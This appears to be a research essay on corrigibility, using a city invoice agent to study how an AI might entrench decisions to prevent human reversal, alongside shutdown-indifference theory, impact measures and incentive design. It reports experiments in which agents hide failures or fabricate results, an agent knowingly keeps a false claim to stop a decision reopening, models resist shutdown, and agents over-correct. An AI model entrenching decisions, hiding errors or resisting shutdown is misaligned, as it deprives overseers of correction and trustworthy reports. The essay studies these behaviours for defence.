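Suppose a standing decision earns 100 points and a reversed one earns nothing. The agent loses 2 points by hurrying but cuts the chance of reversal from 50% to zero. Without the utility indifference correction, the agent expects 98 points from hurrying and 50 from waiting, so it hurries. With the correction, it expects 98 from hurrying and 100 from waiting, so it waits. The correction therefore removes the motive to entrench a decision to prevent its reversal.

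This approach doesn't give the agent a motive to keep reversal cheap. If hurrying earns even one extra point because the city likes prompt service, the agent expects 101 points from hurrying and 100 from waiting, so it will hurry even if that adds €9,000 to the cost of a reversal. Soares and colleagues prove the general result for shutdown: the agent will accept any loss in its ability to shut down in exchange for any gain, however small, in its normal task. Since most organisations want fast agents, this weakness would often matter.

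They also prove that before the button is pressed, the agent acts as if it never will be. A travel agent built this way would always book the non-refundable €540 hotel room and never the €600 one with free cancellation, even if its managers cancelled half of all trips. The non-refundable room would then cost €540 on average and the flexible one €300.

The agent also gains if humans reverse its failures, because it is credited with what it would expect from decisions that stand. Suppose a gamble pays 200 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 20. If the agent can ensure that a human reverses every failure, it values the gamble at 200 and prefers it to a safe choice worth 100. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news, and suggest that a different kind of counterfactual reasoning might avoid it.

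### Later work on corrigibility

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a naive version of the correction, which credits the agent only with what it expects once it has reached the point where a human can press the shutdown button. Such an agent may still try to avoid reaching that point. If a decision is worth 100 points without a review but only 60 once a slow review begins, the agent gains 40 by finishing before the reviewer arrives, whatever correction it receives after a reversal. Carey's alternative credits the agent with what it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown altogether.

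In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) set out conditions under which utility indifference keeps an agent responsive to instructions and benefits the user. Two of these conditions are that the agent must still be able to obey later, however it behaved earlier, and that caution must have no downside. Entrenchment violates the first, at least for decisions that can no longer be undone, and a hold period violates the second if it delays useful work.

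According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), Carey and Everitt also propose broader requirements, including keeping a human well enough informed to request shutdown when it would help, and making sure that shutdown does no harm. If the no-harm requirement also covered reversal, it would come close to what the city needs, because the agent would have to limit the losses that a reversal causes. *Corrigibility Transformation* offers a way to turn any goal into one that accepts updates. An agent that accepts a new goal can be told to undo its old decisions, but by then it may already have made them expensive to undo.

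In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) separates caution about irreversible effects from obedience in the agent's objective, giving each its own term. Nayebi also shows that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent, so an agent can respond to every human instruction and still leave people worse off. The invoice agent would be an example if it reversed the format as soon as someone asked, at a cost of €9,700.

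Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that agents will resist shutdown as readily as these theories suggest. An agent that cares about what people want should take a request to stop as evidence that something is wrong, and may then prefer to stop. The same reasoning suggests that a well-disposed agent would help reverse a decision once a human asked. But if things move quickly, the thirtieth supplier may join before anyone asks, even if the agent never resists.

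### Interruptions that the agent does not learn from

A learning agent might start to avoid corrections simply because they have lowered its rewards in the past. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so working outdoors earns only 0.5 on average. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather it carried in the boxes.

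Their solution is to treat the interruption as separate from the task. The human temporarily takes over the robot's behaviour, and the robot learns as if no further interruption will occur. They prove that one common learning method, Q-learning, already has this property under suitable conditions, and that another, Sarsa, needs only a simple change.

The equivalent for the invoice agent would be to leave its score unchanged when a human reverses a decision. The agent would then have no reason to hurry past the review, but it would also be rewarded for the faulty format as though it had chosen well. Orseau and Armstrong can ignore interruptions because they assume that the reward is already correct, and rain has nothing to do with how well the robot works. A reversal usually contains information about the quality of the decision, so a training method that ignores reversals removes the bad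 incentive but also prevents the agent from learning from them.

Their proofs for the two learning methods also assume that the agent can get from any situation to any other, which rules out permanent losses. For environments without that guarantee, they judge the agent against the best it could do from its current situation. An agent that had entrenched a bad decision could therefore still meet the standard.

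### Do impact measures count other people's reliance?

Impact measures penalise an agent for side effects, so they bear on what it does before anyone requests a correction. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) builds such a penalty from two parts: a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at this step, and a measure of how far the actual state departs from it. Relative reachability measures how many possible states have become harder to reach:

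*d* = (1/|*S*|) Σₛ max(*R*(*b*, *s*) − *R*(*c*, *s*), 0).

Here |*S*| is the number of possible states, *b* is the baseline, *c* is the current state, and *R* is how easily the agent can get from one state to another. In the simplest version, *R* is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't.

Whether the penalty includes reliance depends on what the designer counts as part of a state. If a state consists only of the city's own settings, the agent can fully restore the earlier state by switching the old format back on. The penalty is then zero, however many suppliers have paid to adapt.

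Suppose instead that the state records whether each supplier has adapted, and that suppliers can't get their money back. After *n* suppliers have adapted, the agent can reach only one in 2ⁿ of the original states, so the total penalty is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. The penalty is 0.5 after one supplier and 0.97 after five. The next twenty-five suppliers add only 0.03, while the cost of reversal rises from €2,500 to €10,000. The penalty would therefore discourage the agent from signing up the first supplier but would do little to stop it from continuing to the thirtieth.

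Attainable utility preservation, which generalises relative reachability, penalises an action for changing the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. If the designer includes 100 goals, each to spare a different supplier a wasted expense, every supplier that adapts adds 0.01 to the penalty. The penalty therefore grows with reliance, reaching 0.30 when thirty suppliers have adapted. If the goals concern only what the agent can do for itself, the penalty may not reflect the suppliers' losses.

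An impact measure can therefore count reliance, but only if its designers include it. The measure can also discourage the agent from reversing a decision. Cancelling arrangements with thirty suppliers is a large change compared with doing nothing, and attainable utility preservation penalises changes in either direction. The agent would need an exemption for corrections a human has requested, much as POLAR would have needed one for customers' returns.

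### What agents have done in experiments

Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether AI agents get others to rely on their decisions, or act quickly, to avoid having those decisions reversed. The existing evidence is about related behaviour, mostly hiding errors.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 simple tasks in which something was broken or missing, such as the tool for opening a file, without telling them to lie. When they couldn't open the file, GPT-4.1 failed to report the problem in 27.5% of cases, the lowest rate, and Kimi-k2 in 97.5%. Some agents that couldn't download a document wrote one and presented it as the download. Instructions against such behaviour reduced it only a little.

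The tests used 2025 models and don't show why the agents hid their failures. Guo and colleagues define deception as a gap between what happened and what the agent reported, so an agent can meet the definition without planning to avoid correction. But a hidden failure takes longer to find, and more people can rely on the faulty work in the meantime.

An example in *Trilemma* (2026) comes closer to entrenchment. An agent represented an employee, Alice, in a staffing discussion. To keep her off a project, it posted that she had never done a staged rollout (a gradual release of software), although she had done two. The agent recognised that this was false and considered editing the message. Three minutes later it decided not to, and it told Alice that a correction could have reopened the staffing decision and put her back on the project. A colleague later cited the false claim as the reason she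 was unsuitable, and another employee's agent repeated it.

The agent knowingly left an error in place to keep a decision from being reopened, while others relied on the error. This is only one transcript, though, and the agent was protecting Alice's interests. It didn't try to get more people to rely on the error.

Experiments on shutdown provide weaker evidence. Thorstad discusses a test by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solving maths problems learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When asked to comply, they resisted in 2%, 0% and 72% of runs respectively. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting entirely when told how to shut themselves down. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions, and no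 outsider was relying on the models' answers.

Højmark and Newman (2026) describe a related behaviour in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. While reading transcripts of ordinary tests, they noticed that GLM-5.3 sometimes reasons, unprompted, that training may reinforce what it does now and so shape later models. The goals it was protecting seemed to be ones it thought its developers wanted. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about rewards during training.

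An agent would need similar foresight to entrench a decision on purpose, because it would have to consider how its actions now would affect human control later. But GLM-5.3 was reasoning about changes to models, and the report describes no case where it used outsiders' reliance to protect a decision.

### Changing what the agent is scored on

The simplest remedy is to stop counting a reversal in itself against the agent. The city could instead have someone check a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody has challenged, and score each on whether it was right given what the agent could have known. An entrenched mistake would then count the same as a reversed one, so the agent would gain nothing by reaching the thirtieth supplier.

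The city also wants the agent to report its own errors. Suppose it deducts 100 points for an error that somebody else finds, and the chance of that is 20%. An agent that hides an error then loses 20 points on average, so the deduction for an error it reports itself has to be less than 20. That deduction could start at zero and rise by half a point for each party that relies on the decision. Once thirty suppliers had relied on it, the deduction would be 15 points, so the agent would do best to report at once but would still do better to report late than to hide the error.

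The city shouldn't go further and pay a bonus that makes a reported error worth more than a correct decision. The agent could then profit by making errors and reporting them. Soares and colleagues similarly prove that if the reward for shutting down is too high, an agent has a reason to get its shutdown button pressed.

Rewards for disclosure may also teach an agent to disclose only when it expects a reward. In some examples OpenAI has published from the training of an internal model, the model added warnings or disclosures with training in mind. Even if those warnings were accurate, the city would need to check that its agent still reports errors when it has no reason to think anyone is scoring it.

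A limit on early reliance works whatever the agent's motives are. It could stop the agent from signing up more than ten suppliers before a human has reviewed the format. Reversal would then cost at most €4,000 and save at least €6,000. The limit has to apply to the decision as a whole, or ten agents could sign up ten suppliers each.

The city could also announce that it will reverse serious errors whatever the cost, so that an agent has nothing to gain from entrenchment. That would do nothing about entrenchment through speed. With forty suppliers, a reversal would cost €13,000 to prevent €10,000 of harm, and the suppliers would bear most of that cost unless the city compensated them.

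### Agents that give way too easily or never commit

An agent trained to welcome correction may reverse decisions that were right. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested how agents respond when someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. With no safeguard, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 over-corrected in about 42% of cases. A rule that the agent must find new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work reduced this to 13%. Blocking destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence, or a user confirmed the request, reduced it to 12%, though the agents still often admitted to mistakes they hadn't made.

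Such a gate shouldn't let the agent argue indefinitely with a human authorized to reverse the decision. A second confirmation is a reasonable compromise, because it catches a careless accusation and delays a determined manager by only a few seconds.

An agent can also avoid reversals by never deciding anything. Orseau and Armstrong mention a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. Similarly, an invoice agent that kept every format under consideration would never have a decision reversed. Suppose a correct decision is worth €500 to the city, 2% of decisions are wrong, and each error costs €2,500 when the review catches it at five suppliers. An agent that never commits then gives up an average of €440 per decision.

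Training an agent to have no preference about how long it runs has a similar drawback. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues on agents that collect coins in a simple grid and can press a button to extend the game. The training rewards the agents for having no preference between short and long games, so they choose between them at random, even when the long game offers far more coins. An invoice agent with no preference about how long its decisions last would have no reason to entrench a bad format, but it might also let a good one lapse.

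The city can discourage both haste and endless delay by charging the agent for the risk it creates. If 2% of decisions are wrong and each relying party adds €300 to the cost of reversal, signing up one more supplier before the review adds €6 to the expected loss. An agent that pays this charge, and gets credit for the benefits of its correct decisions, will sign up a supplier that gains €50 by starting early and let one that gains €2 wait for the review. If the decision had a 50% chance of being wrong, the charge would be €150 and both suppliers would wait. The city should keep charging after the thirtieth supplier, even though further suppliers add nothing to the expected loss in the model, because otherwise an agent that had reached thirty could sign up everyone else for free.
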